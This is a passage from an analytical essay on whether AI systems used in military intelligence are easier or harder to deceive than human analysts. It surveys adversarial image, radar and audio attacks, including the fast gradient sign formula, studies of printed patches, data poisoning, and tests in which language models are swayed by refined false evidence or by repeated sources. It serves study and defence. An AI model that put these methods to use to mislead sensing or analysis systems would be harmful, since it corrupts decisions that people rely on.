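Suppose instead that only two of the three reports arrive. If Karsia were faking them, it would have sent all three, so the channel must be honest, and the chance of an attack is 52%. Two reports are therefore far stronger evidence here than three that agree. But a competent deceiver would know this and leave one out, so Tovland can't simply make it a rule to trust incomplete evidence.

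In this example, agreement among the reports never pushes the estimate below 2%, because Karsia sends the same reports whether or not it plans to attack. Agreement would lower the estimate if Karsia faked reports only when it was bluffing. Three reports would then appear with probability 0.125 before a real attack and 0.2001 when no attack was coming, and the estimated chance of an attack would fall to 1.3%.

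### The cost of suspicion

If the channel was honest and the attack is real, a staff that puts the chance of attack at 3% after three true reports has wrongly dismissed a good warning. The next table repeats the calculation with different starting levels of suspicion.

| Suspected chance that Karsia controls the channel | Chance of attack after one report | Chance of attack after three reports |
|---|---|---|
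| 0 | 17% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 17% | 70% |
| 1% | 15% | 21% |
| 5% | 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 5% | 3% |

A 1% chance that a rival controls one of the channels cuts the final estimate from 95% to 21%. From about 2% upward, three reports count for less than one. Few staffs could say whether that chance is 0.1% or 5%, yet the conclusion depends almost entirely on it.

The number can't come from the reports either. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes a general argument of this kind in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025), a review of the book, explains that anyone using data of doubtful quality needs a theory of which data to ignore or play down. That theory has to come from outside the data, and a wrong theory gives a worse result than no theory. Tangredi's commercial software would be in the first row of the table. Golikov was near the last row in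 March 1941, when he attributed talk of war to British or German disinformation.

People may also suspect deception too often. Heuer notes that successful deceptions are memorable, while historians and the public pay little attention to operations in which nobody attempted deception. An analyst who judges by what comes to mind will therefore think deception is more common than it is. A model that learned about intelligence from histories of famous deceptions could overestimate it in the same way. A rival could also encourage this suspicion by letting Tovland discover one obvious fake shortly before the true signs of an attack appear.

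A report from a channel that the rival can't reach helps most. One such report, with the same tenfold strength as before, raises the estimated chance of an attack from 3% to 23%, and a second raises it to 75%. Ten more reports through the telephone exchange would leave the estimate near 2%.

A program can do this arithmetic correctly, but only if someone has recorded which reports share a channel. Without that record, it will multiply the odds by ten three times and return 95%. A language model writing a summary might not do the calculation at all.

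### Why machines might be easier to deceive

The deceiver's largest new advantage is probably rehearsal. With a copy of Tovland's model, Karsia can test 500 versions of a false story on it to find one that works, which it can't do with Tovland's staff. Even if each version has only a 1% chance of fooling the copy, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%, and Tovland never learns of the versions that failed. *The Battle with Data*, an article from Marine Corps University, warns that military AI risks becoming predictable to an adversary.

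British deceivers had similar feedback in 1944, when decrypted messages showed them how the Germans were interpreting the story. But it came from one real staff during the operation, and the British couldn't start again if they made a mistake. The advantage of a copy depends on how closely it resembles the system in use. Tovland may combine several models, feed them secret data and change the instructions every month. A story that fools Karsia's practice copy might then fail. Tovland can also rehearse by inventing deceptions and trying them on its own system, although it has to guess what Karsia will think of.

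A state that runs the same model at many desks also risks having the copies make the same mistakes. Suppose five analysts each have a 30% chance of believing a false story, and their errors are independent. A majority of them will believe it 16% of the time. Five identical copies that receive the same evidence will tend to fail together, so their majority vote will be wrong close to 30% of the time. Human analysts are less independent than this example assumes, since they read the same reports and answer to the same superiors. Most of Israel's analysts accepted the Concept in 1973. A government can also use models from different developers, which helps to the extent that those models make different mistakes.

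The rival can also stage the patterns that a model learns. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) lists conditions under which machine learning works well, taken from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. They include large sets of examples with known answers, clear feedback and a pattern that does not change quickly. War seldom meets these conditions, because each war has unusual features and a side that knows how its opponent's software was trained has a reason to do something unfamiliar. Lindsay expects adversaries to poison data and to move a conflict into places or forms the software was not trained on.

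A rival can influence training data without touching a computer. If Karsia holds a large coastal exercise every autumn for eight years without attacking, any system trained on those years will learn to classify the exercise as harmless. In the ninth year, the exercise can be cover for an attack. Egypt did much the same to human analysts, but an analyst in Tovland may ask what Karsia would need for an invasion that it doesn't need for an exercise, and look for that. A model that has learned only from counts of past exercises has no basis for making this check unless its designers build it in.

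Lindsay's position is more mixed than his title suggests. He lists intelligence analysis among the more promising military uses of AI because it is office work with settled procedures, shielded from the disorder of the battlefield. That fairly describes how reports move through a headquarters, but not what they contain, some of which the rival may have chosen.

### Prediction, judgment and motive

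Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that machine analysis need not make people less important. In their account, machine learning lowers the cost of *prediction*, meaning the use of available information to fill in what is missing. Good data and clear *judgment*, meaning decisions about what matters and how much, then become more valuable because prediction depends on them. Lindsay adds that adversaries will therefore target data and judgment.

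This use of "judgment" is narrower than the everyday one. Under this definition, working out whether Karsia intends to attack would count as prediction, since it fills in a missing fact. Judgment is deciding whether a 23% chance is enough for Tovland to put missiles on alert. Software can't settle that unless someone specifies how much worse a missed warning is than a false alarm. A deceiver can exploit this by creating a situation that Tovland's leaders have never discussed, in which even an accurate estimate doesn't tell them what to do.

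Hughes (2020), in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines*, argues that people infer the motive for an unclear act by imagining why a mind like theirs would have done it, whereas a neural network looks for statistical patterns. He cites a RAND wargame in which human players withdrew forces to calm a crisis and the machines tended to treat the withdrawal as a tactical opening. If that is typical, a deceiver can fake an intention just by producing movements that the software associates with it.

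But the human habit of imagining a rival's reasons can also help a deceiver, because the analyst may imagine the wrong ones. Stalin asked why Churchill would warn him about Germany, found a plausible motive, and so ignored a true warning. Hughes was also writing before language models could produce a fluent page about a rival's motives. Current models can, which weakens his description of the technology, but this doesn't mean they can tell a real motive from one the rival has written for them to find.

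### Fog-of-war machines

In 2019, Geist and Blumenthal considered what would happen if the deceiver also had AI. They described a "fog of war machine", an automated planner that designs decoys, false radio traffic and arrangements of real equipment to confuse an opponent. They based the idea on a technique in which one program generates fakes while another learns to detect them, and each improves by learning from the other's output. They argued that this method, which can generate photographs of people who don't exist, could also generate convincing sensor readings of nonexistent missile launchers.

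They argue that the deceiver has the advantage because it has better information. The hiding side can study its own forces as closely as it likes and build an accurate model of how they look on radar or in radio traffic, while the searching side must build its model from partial and possibly false observations. Lin describes the same asymmetry in Geist's book. A state can test countermeasures on a simulation of the attack it fears, but the attacker has to plan without knowing which countermeasures it will face.

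That asymmetry also weakens forgery detectors, because they need genuine examples for comparison. Geist and Blumenthal suggest that a state could deny its rival those examples by adding signs of forgery to its own real transmissions. Tovland's detector would then either reject genuine intercepts as forgeries or learn to accept those signs as normal.

A planner can try to keep the observer uncertain, without persuading anyone of a particular story. Geist and Blumenthal describe a computer-generated picture that looks like a furnished room at first glance but contains no object that anyone can name, and they ask whether armed forces could do the same to a battlefield. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Geist uses the term "engineered multistability" for situations designed to support several reasonable interpretations, none of which the observer can quickly confirm or rule out. Insight Turkey's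 review of the book lists proposed ingredients for such situations, including forged radio signals, objects built to fool image classifiers and enough material to overload the people watching. Geist thinks this sort of deception might help nuclear deterrence survive by keeping missiles and submarines hard to find.

The confusing picture baffles people as well as software, so the argument supports the claim that deception is getting easier, not that machines are easier to deceive than people. A human staff facing an automated planner would know as little about the rival's forces as software would, and would sort through the false traffic more slowly. Geist and Blumenthal identify one weakness specific to software. Programs that combine readings from many sensors to track many objects must use approximations, which sometimes give wrong answers even when the data are good. A deceiver that understood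 the approximation could arrange its forces to cause the error where it was useful.

### Why machines might be harder to deceive

A system that reads many sources forces a deceiver to fake more things consistently. An inflatable launcher may look real in a photograph, but a real one also gives off heat, has a characteristic radar reflection, and needs fuel trucks and a crew with supplies. Suppose a false story has a 95% chance of surviving comparison with each source, and the comparisons are independent. It then has about a 60% chance of surviving ten comparisons but only an 8% chance of surviving fifty. A program might be able to compare a suspicious launcher with fifty sources in ten minutes, which a human staff couldn't do.

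Geist accepts part of this. In Lin's account of the book, many situations on the ground could explain the same readings, and extra sensors rule out some of the false ones. But the system must also reconcile each new reading with all the others. In the worst case, this work grows faster than anyone can add computing power, so the correct answer arrives too late. Lin points out that the worst case may never come up in practice and that an approximate answer is often good enough. That reassurance depends on the designers' simplifying assumptions, which a rival might deliberately break.

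Geist's conclusion that more data will not lift the fog of war and Tangredi's advice to buy more sensors could both be right, although they appear to conflict. In the telephone exchange example, more reports through a channel that Karsia may control add almost nothing, no matter how many there are, while a single report from a sensor outside Karsia's reach can raise the estimate almost eightfold. The same distinction limits the argument from fifty sources. If forty of them repeat one news agency, the deceiver has to fool only that agency and the other ten sources, some of which may be websites where it can post. Having many sources also gives little protection against ambiguity-increasing deception, because disagreement among them serves the deceiver's purpose.

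Software might also be less attached to an old view. Heuer describes how analysts receive evidence in small pieces and compare each day's reports with the previous day's. No single item seems to justify a change of mind, and analysts seldom have time to reread the whole file. Once the staff has put its view in writing, the analyst and the organisation have an interest in defending it. Heuer gives an extreme example from the Second World War, when British intelligence tried to make the Germans distrust one of its double agents so that the others would look more reliable. The Germans went on trusting the man however blatantly he behaved.

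A machine analyst could reread the whole file every morning without seeing yesterday's conclusion and with no reputation of its own to protect, but only if its users leave that conclusion out of the file. An office that stores its past assessments in a searchable database may put it straight back in, and the officers who sign the report still have careers to protect. The attachment that makes analysts slow to correct a mistaken view also makes them slow to abandon a correct one because of a single planted report. A system without that attachment may be better than people at resisting deceptions that confirm an existing belief, but easier to mislead with vivid new evidence.

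The last advantage comes after Tovland discovers a deception. It can save everything its system received during the crisis, rerun the system without the decoys, then without the video, and see which item changed the conclusion. It can then repair the fault and test the repair on the same material. Nobody can do this with a human staff, because the analysts now know how the crisis turned out.

But retesting covers only the deceptions that Tovland has found, and Karsia can choose a different one next time. An article in *Proceedings* (2022), the magazine of the US Naval Institute, warns that deep-learning systems can outperform older ones in straightforward tests even though no one can see how they will later fail. Lindsay recounts a related objection that the computer scientist David Parnas raised to the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Its software would have had to tell warheads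 from decoys when the designers knew the characteristics of neither, and the enemy could change some of those characteristics on the day of battle. Parnas thought that no realistic test was possible before the system's first use, and he resigned from the panel advising on its computing.

Crisis assessment is easier to check than missile defence in one respect, because the system runs every day and Tovland soon learns whether most of its answers were right. But nearly all of those days are quiet, so after ten years Tovland might have more than 3,000 correct reports that no attack was coming and no example of how the system behaves when a false story hides a real attack.

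## Laboratory attacks on image and sensor recognition

Years without a crisis give a system no exposure to deception, but researchers can produce any number of attacks in a laboratory. They have done this most thoroughly for the recognition step, where every picture has a right answer and a computer can count the errors. Attackers who can edit the image file can make many recognition models fail. They are much less successful when they have to print a pattern and put it in front of a real camera, in large part because of the pattern's distance from the camera.

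### How a small change flips a label

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. It multiplies and adds these numbers in many layers, using *parameters* learned in training, to compute a score for each possible label. It then chooses the label with the highest score. MIT Technology Review's *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled* (2019) explains that developers can calculate how to adjust the parameters so that a picture gets the right label, and that an attacker can use similar mathematics to adjust the picture so that it gets a wrong one.

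The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues published in 2014:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. L is the *loss*, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient, ∇ₓL, gives, for each pixel, how quickly the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter, and "sign" keeps only whether that change is up or down. The step ε is small, perhaps 1% of the range from black to white. The formula makes every pixel slightly brighter or darker, whichever makes the model more wrong.

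A toy model shows why random noise of the same size does so little. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each value by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and reports a launcher if the total is above zero. This picture scores 0.5. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction lowers the total by 0.0001 per pixel, or 1 altogether, so the score falls to −0.5 and the model no longer reports a launcher. With random shifts of the same size, the increases and decreases mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.01, a hundredth as much. Real networks are more complicated than a single sum, but for small changes to a given picture they often behave roughly like one.

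The early attacks altered image files and often failed if the picture was rotated or resized. Four researchers at MIT overcame this by calculating a surface pattern that worked across many simulated angles and distances, then printing it on a plastic turtle. A recognition model labelled the turtle as a rifle as they turned it through a full circle. Other researchers designed *adversarial patches*, conspicuous, brightly patterned stickers that cover a limited area but can change the colours within it without restriction.

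### What the attacker has to know

The American research organisation RAND examined how much of this would matter to the US military. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagine a force that uses cameras, radar and intercepted speech to search for a valuable asset that its enemy wants to hide. Software combines the three sources, and people review the detections it reports. The researchers leave decoys and false alarms for later work, so their findings concern missed warnings.

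Their first experiment measured how much keeping a model secret protects it from attack. They trained a small model to sort tiny pictures into ten categories, such as cars and ships, and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. An attacker without a copy of the model had to train a substitute and hope that pictures altered to mislead the substitute would *transfer*, meaning they would also mislead the original.

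| What the attacker had | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Neither the training data nor the design | 18% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
| The complete model | 8% |

Random guessing would score 10%, so secrecy preserved at most ten percentage points of accuracy, and the model was close to useless even when the attacker knew nothing specific about it. The test favored the attacker, who could alter every pixel of the file, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the picture collection was so uniform that any substitute would closely resemble the original. Blurring the attacker's training pictures to imitate a rival with a different camera raised the model's accuracy under attack only from 18% to 20%.

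### Printed patches seen from the air

The team had full knowledge of the target models. When they added patches to image files, detection rates fell almost to zero. For a field test, they had a drone film a Jeep driving around a desert property in California, with printed patches on the vehicle or on the ground along its route. At about 100 feet, the patches sometimes made the software mark the Jeep as two separate objects. Higher up, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect stopped. The technical account, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), calls the physical attacks "entirely ineffective".

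That verdict needs some qualification because none of the models was state of the art, none had a category for Jeeps, and the one trained on satellite images often labelled the Jeep as a building even without a patch. The team also computed the patches using images of other places and judged some of the results by eye.

Attackers who could prepare for the exact scene did better. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) photographed a street from a tenth floor and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They calculated patches for those two scenes, printed them and filmed them on three cars. The detector's average confidence that a car was present fell by between 25% and 80%, depending on the car, the light and the patch's position. They did not film cars with meaningless patches of the same size for comparison. In their digital tests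 on the street scene, a random pattern on the roof cut confidence by 29%, compared with 71% for the calculated one, so some of the effect in the field may have come from covering the roof.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found a larger effect of this kind. Their detector's score on a standard 100-point measure of finding and labelling objects fell from 56 to 6 with a calculated patch on each car's roof, and to 20 with a random patch. The random patch thus lowered the score by 36 points, compared with 50 for the calculated one. Their physical results reproduce those of Du and colleagues and do not count as a second field test.

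Measuring the effect of any deception requires subtracting the errors that would have happened anyway, as Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) do throughout *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They designed roof decals using only colours that their printer could reproduce, and compared each with an ordinary decal of the same size. Against software that draws boxes around vehicles, the adversarial pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points to the failure rate. Software that marks each pixel as vehicle or background was sometimes much more vulnerable, and on one model the pattern added up to 60 points.

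In simulated views from almost directly overhead, a decal's success rate against one of the models it was designed to defeat fell with height, from 69% at 19 to 30 metres to 18% at 30 to 40 metres and 4% above 50 metres. Across all heights, success fell from 29% when the camera was within ten degrees of overhead to zero beyond 60 degrees. Shrestha and colleagues then photographed printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles, at distances scaled to match the simulation. None of the 21 attempts within the simulated range worked. A true success rate of 13% would still produce 21 straight failures about one time in 20, so the test cannot rule out the 12% that the simulation predicted. They make no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors.

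A decal two metres wide is roughly 36 pixels across when each pixel spans 5.6 centimetres of ground, the scale for which Shrestha and colleagues designed theirs. In satellite images at 30 centimetres per pixel, the same decal is only about seven pixels across, which leaves little room for a pattern. It would have to be almost 11 metres wide to span 36 pixels again. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker facing distant aircraft might need patches at least the size of football fields, which would suit only a fixed or semi-permanent site.

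They also argue that video defeats the method on a moving vehicle. Even if a patch worked in 99% of frames, it would fail about once every 3.3 seconds against a camera recording 30 frames a second. That assumes errors in successive frames are independent, but frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. A satellite that passes overhead a few times a day gives the defender far fewer chances to detect the vehicle.

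### Models that combine images and text

Newer recognition systems let a user describe in words what to look for. Shrestha and colleagues tested their decal on one of these, CLIPSeg. They had designed the decal against two other models that don't take written instructions, but it still had appreciable success on CLIPSeg with either of two descriptions of the target, so rewording the description is not much of a defence.

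Models trained on pictures with captions can also give too much weight to words in the picture. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, and their CLIP model labelled the apple an iPod. The attack required no calculation. It is unclear how far this applies to crisis imagery. Lettering on a truck's roof would have to be very large for a satellite to resolve it, but the same trick would be easy in photographs taken on the ground and posted online.

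### Radar and intercepted speech

Few people can read radar images, so armed forces are tempted to use software. Zhang and colleagues simulated *corner reflectors*, cheap metal shapes that bounce a radar pulse straight back and appear as bright spots. With a reflector a foot wide on each vehicle, their model's score for finding and naming the vehicles fell from 57 to 32. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. The model scored 56 after being retrained on examples with reflectors, so the trick might work only until the defender noticed it. An enemy with a suitable transmitter could put false objects anywhere in a radar image, but this would mislead people as well as software.

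In the study's speech tests, the team recorded the phrase "we plan on retreating" and added faint, carefully calculated static. A person still heard the original phrase, but a transcription program produced "continue forward". In a crisis, an error like that could reverse the meaning of an intercepted message.

Calculated static was less effective at hiding who was speaking. A program that normally identified 82% of Mandarin speakers still identified 70% with calculated static, compared with 56% when the team added ordinary static and 32% when it lowered the recording's sampling rate. Even a 10% reduction in that rate, which listeners could not hear, seriously impaired identification. The comparison is slightly unfair because the calculated static was designed to mislead transcription programs, not speaker identification. Still, it shows that a machine can fail on a degraded recording that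 a person understands perfectly well, even when the attacker uses no AI.

Neither result transfers easily to a real intercept. When the team sent recordings through a small radio, it added so much noise that the software could not transcribe even the unaltered ones. Zhang and colleagues note that a later method, FAKEBOB, needs no copy of the target model and succeeded in 70% to 100% of tests in which the audio was played through the air. However, such tests usually place a loudspeaker next to a microphone in a quiet room.

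### Decoys, camouflage and the human check

An enemy can hide a launcher from both people and software by putting it under a tarpaulin. Hartnett and colleagues therefore propose that an adversarial patch should count as a serious threat only if it works better than such cheap alternatives. Most of the physical attacks above fail that test. An inflatable launcher can also fool an analyst who checks the photograph, which no patch can do.

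The errors that only machines make look absurd to a person, such as the turtle labelled as a rifle. David Danks, a philosopher then at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in IEEE Spectrum that adversarial attacks largely don't affect people, so a human reviewer should be able to catch them. But Hava Siegelmann, who managed the Pentagon's main research programme on the subject, told MIT Technology Review that these attacks are dangerous because people cannot identify them. The two claims are compatible, because a reviewer may not see that someone has altered the pixels but can still see that the object is not a rifle.

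This protection works only if the reviewer can look at the original picture without hurrying. Google researchers reported in 2018 that some altered images also pushed people towards the wrong answer when they saw each one for less than a tenth of a second. More importantly, as Danks points out, software on the sensor may pass on its findings without keeping the image. A reviewer who receives only the words "missile launcher, 94%" has no picture to check them against.

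Human review also works much better against false detections than missed ones. If a pattern makes a harmless truck register as a launcher, a reviewer can look at the truck, but if a pattern keeps a launcher from registering at all, there is no detection to review. Adversarial patches are therefore better suited to causing a missed warning than a false alarm, for which decoys would work better. The exception is an attempt to overwhelm the reviewers. Zhang and colleagues describe how large numbers of false detections could take up so much of a staff's time that it had to ignore the software altogether.

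The attacks that are hardest for people to notice tend to require the most access. Changing every pixel by 1% requires getting into the rival's network, and an intruder with that access could do more damage by other means. A patch requires only a printer, but anyone looking at the picture will see a garish rectangle on the roof. The turtle was an exception to this trade-off, but only at a range of a few feet.

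### Detecting synthetic satellite images

Karsia could also fabricate an entire satellite image. In 2021 a team led by Bo Zhao, a geographer at the University of Washington, generated false satellite images of Tacoma in the visual style of Seattle and Beijing. The team showed that software could distinguish them from genuine images by differences in colour, texture and sharpness. But all the fakes came from one type of generator, so a detector trained on them may learn to recognise only that generator's traces.

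Work on ordinary photographs suggests that detectors of fake images are seriously limited when they face an unfamiliar type of generator. Utkarsh Ojha and colleagues reported in 2023 that a detector trained on pictures from one family of generators classified most pictures from a newer family as real. A detector they built on a general-purpose image model not trained to spot fakes did much better, but still made errors. A state that keeps its generator private gives its rival no samples to train on, and can test its fakes against every public detector before using one.

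False alarms also add up. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine images and a staff receives 10,000 genuine images a day, the staff will have to clear 100 of them daily even if there are no fakes. Like a provenance check, the detector cannot expose decoys.

### Defences and their limits

The most direct defence is to train the model on attacked inputs, as RAND did with the radar reflectors. Zhang and colleagues think an attacker can use a trick only once if the defender discovers it, because it is easy to train a model against a specific example. They expect a countermeasure to take days or weeks to develop and hours to install as a software update. The time it takes to notice the attack varies widely, depending on luck and the frequency of spot checks. An attack that hides something gives no sign that it has happened, and a single use may be enough in a crisis that lasts a week.

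Other changes to the model had drawbacks. Keeping several models in reserve, in case a rival stole the one in use, meant dividing the training data among them. Three models, each trained on a third of the data, scored only 10% to 12% under an attack in which the model trained on all the data scored 18%. Scrambling the pixels in a secret way weakened the attacks but cut the model's ordinary accuracy by 20%. Running each image through the software at several magnifications looks more promising, because patches tend to work only at certain scales, but Zhang and colleagues propose this without reporting a test.

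A system that combines sensors is harder to deceive, since paint that confuses a camera does not affect a radar, but it still matters how the system resolves disagreements between them. Zhang and colleagues examine a 2018 crash in Arizona, involving no attempt at deception, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road. The car had a camera, a radar and a laser scanner. Two of the three failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed. The software also changed its classification of her at least six times in under six seconds, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a system keep a continuous history of every object, whatever its current label, so that it does not lose track of a launcher when one sensor starts misclassifying it as a truck.

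DARPA, the American defence research agency, announced the GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) in 2019 to develop defences against broad classes of attack. GARD researchers released public tools for testing models, including a testbed called Armory. A second DARPA programme, SABER, followed in 2025. It is meant to create a team that attacks military AI systems as an enemy would, combining adversarial examples with electronic warfare and network intrusion. This work bears more directly on what a rival could do to a working system, but detailed results are likely to be secret.

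### Public models and secret ones

Almost all the published evidence comes from models that anyone can download, and the success of an attack varies enormously among them. In tests by Shrestha and colleagues, the same decal seen from the same angle succeeded against between 1% and 88% of vehicles, depending on the model. Because public models vary so much, their average is weak evidence of how vulnerable a secret model would be.

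Failed attacks are also hard to interpret. One model in that study at first appeared immune because a decal designed specifically to fool it succeeded only 0.5% of the time, no more often than an ordinary decal. The researchers then found and fixed a fault in their method, and the success rate rose to 5.9%. When a government reports that its secret model withstood an attack, the reason may likewise be a weakness in the attack.

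Published studies may also exaggerate the danger. RAND's researchers could not reproduce some of the academic attacks they tried, and they suspected that the original papers included only the best examples. They recommended that the Pentagon repeat the knowledge experiment on the models it uses. Tovland could run that test on its own system this year, but Karsia would still have to guess at the results from substitute models.

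## Tests of language models given false evidence

Adversarial patches make recognition software malfunction, whereas Garbo deceived his controllers in 1944 with false reports that they understood correctly. Researchers have put language models in a similar position by giving them invented evidence in ordinary prose, without hidden instructions or tampering with the model or its files. Models that rejected a false claim on its own often accepted it after reading three short pieces of invented support. It is less clear that they were wrong to be persuaded, because the most direct of these tests includes no true claims for comparison.

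### Evidence improved over several rounds

In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) started from 1,600 real news articles in eight fields, including politics, crime, health and sport. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write three false claims about each article, 4,800 in total. One of the three was easy to recognise as false, one mixed truth with invention, and the hardest to recognise stayed close to the article but distorted it.

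GPT-4.1 then produced the evidence by playing three roles. As planner, it wrote three social media comments implying that the claim was true. As reviewer, it assessed how authentic each comment looked. As refiner, it rewrote the comment to meet the reviewer's objections. The reviewing and rewriting could then repeat. One false claim was that a solar eclipse would disrupt phones across Latin America. The first comment was written as if by a surprised phone user. When the reviewer objected that it gave no source, the refiner attributed the warning to experts on a television network. By the third round, the evidence named Chile's national broadcaster and described interviews with local astronomers.

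Each model under test read a claim with its evidence and rated its belief from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). The table gives the mean scores for the hardest claims.

| Model | No evidence | First drafts | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 3.80 | 4.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
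| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.55 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.69 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 3.71 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 3.36 |

GPT-5's mean belief score roughly doubled. If a score of 3 or less counts as rejecting the claim, GPT-5 rejected 95% of the hardest claims without evidence and 26% with it. Across all seven rows and all three levels of difficulty, belief rose by an average of 93.0%, or about 1.6 points. The percentage makes the change look larger than it is because the scale starts at 1, so a model that moves from 1 to 2 has doubled its score but still disbelieves the claim.

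The first drafts had little effect and made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical. Most of the gain came from a single round of criticism and rewriting. GPT-4.1 did all the reviewing, but the evidence it approved also persuaded GPT-5 and models from two other developers. Karsia may therefore not need a copy of Tovland's model to rehearse a written story. It may not need much text either, since one piece of third-round evidence raised GPT-5's score by 85%.

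The method also worked on false claims that people had circulated. Wan and colleagues took 250 such claims from 16 existing collections. Five rounds of refined evidence raised GPT-5's mean score from 1.65 to 3.14.

Belief in false claims varied by subject, with GPT-5 scoring 3.21 for health and 4.08 for sport on the hardest claims. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers train models more heavily against false health claims, though they did not test this. If they are right, a model's resistance depends partly on whether its developer expected lies about the subject, and developers may not have given priority to lies about troop movements.

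### Whether the models should have believed it

It may be reasonable for a model to believe a national broadcaster that quotes astronomers. Two specialists in detecting misinformation rated 200 pieces of the false evidence without looking anything up. They gave it a mean credibility of 3.79 out of 5 and rated 89.5% of the pieces at 3 or higher. These scores do not show whether the specialists or the models were easier to fool, because the specialists rated the evidence while the models rated the claims. Experiments that give people and models the same task are better suited to that comparison.

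The models also had no way to check the claims, and they were told to judge from the evidence provided. Since every claim was false, a model that weighed evidence sensibly could have got the same score as one that accepted anything well written. Tovland needs a system that changes its assessment when a genuine intercept arrives. The experiment shows that well-written false evidence can change a model's judgement substantially, but it can't show how well the model distinguishes such evidence from genuine reports.

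Wan and colleagues also tested whether changing a model's beliefs changed its advice. They asked 800 everyday questions, such as whether to get vaccinated, before and after each model read the invented evidence. GPT-5 then compared each pair of answers and counted any substantial difference in meaning as a change. GPT-5's own advice changed in 29% of cases and Qwen2.5-72B's in 37.6%. The paper's introduction describes the 29% as shifts from cautious advice, such as waiting for confirmation, to riskier advice, such as acting at once, but the count was not limited to such shifts. The questions also came only from cases in which GPT-5 had first rejected the claim and then accepted it, so the 29% does not measure how often deception succeeds in general.

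A model's existing knowledge gives it some protection. After three rounds, GPT-5's belief averaged 2.86 for the easy claims, which contradicted well-known facts, and 3.91 for the hardest. But a model can't learn from training whether Karsia will attack on Tuesday. It can learn only general expectations, such as that Karsia holds an exercise every autumn, and a deceiver following Magruder's principle would choose a story that fits them.

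None of the tests described here used intelligence reports or a military crisis. The closest subjects in Wan and colleagues' collection were politics and crime, and those claims were based on ordinary news articles. A crisis file would contain more contradictory material, much of it from sources with a known history.

### Noticing a flaw without acting on it

Invented evidence sometimes contains an error that a careful reader could find. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models make use of such errors. They gave six models an office message thread in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think.

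In the customer scenario, one source disagreed with the others and supported its figure with a survey of 2,400 people and a margin of error at least 50 times too narrow for a survey of that size. Each of the six models identified the flaw in at least 95% of trials when it saw the claim alone and was told to review the statistics. When the claim appeared alongside the other sources, the impossible statistics were almost as persuasive as valid ones. Pradhan and Goley measured how far each model's estimate moved from the other sources' average (0) to the dissenting source's figure (1). Claude Opus 4.5 moved 0.67 of the way when the statistics were impossible and 0.68 when they were valid. GPT-5.4 moved 0.48 and 0.58 of the way, respectively.

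This is partly unsurprising, because the models rarely found the flaw in the marketing scenario even when they saw it alone. The customer scenario is the better test. There, Opus 4.5 questioned the impossible margin in only 15% of its written reasoning, and it still endorsed the source in 65% of those cases. In one trial, Sonnet 4.5 called the margin suspicious but still gave the source significant weight.

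Technical jargon from the wrong field was hardly more persuasive to the models than a bare assertion. A deceiver therefore has to describe a plausible method, but may succeed with numbers that the method could not have produced.

Pradhan and Goley also examined the internal activity of Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1. A simple statistical test on that activity could separate valid figures from impossible ones when the models read a claim alone, but did little better than chance when they read the same claim among several sources. This suggests that the models often don't check the figures at all while combining reports. Tovland could have its system examine each report separately before summarising them, but the system might then object to accurate reports too, since all six models criticised every valid claim under the reviewing instructions.

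### Which source a model believes

A situation-assessment system regularly receives conflicting reports. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 openly downloadable models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families handle such conflicts. They showed each model two conflicting tables of facts about an invented person, company or building, with the tables attributed to invented sources. Most models favored tables attributed to government agencies and newspapers over those attributed to private individuals and social media users.

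Repetition reversed the models' preference for the government's table over a social media user's. When the user's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it. The repeated text affected them far more than the number of people vouching for it. The average shift was 34 percentage points when the second copy came from another user and 30 when it came from the same user. When a single copy was attributed to two users, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government's table.

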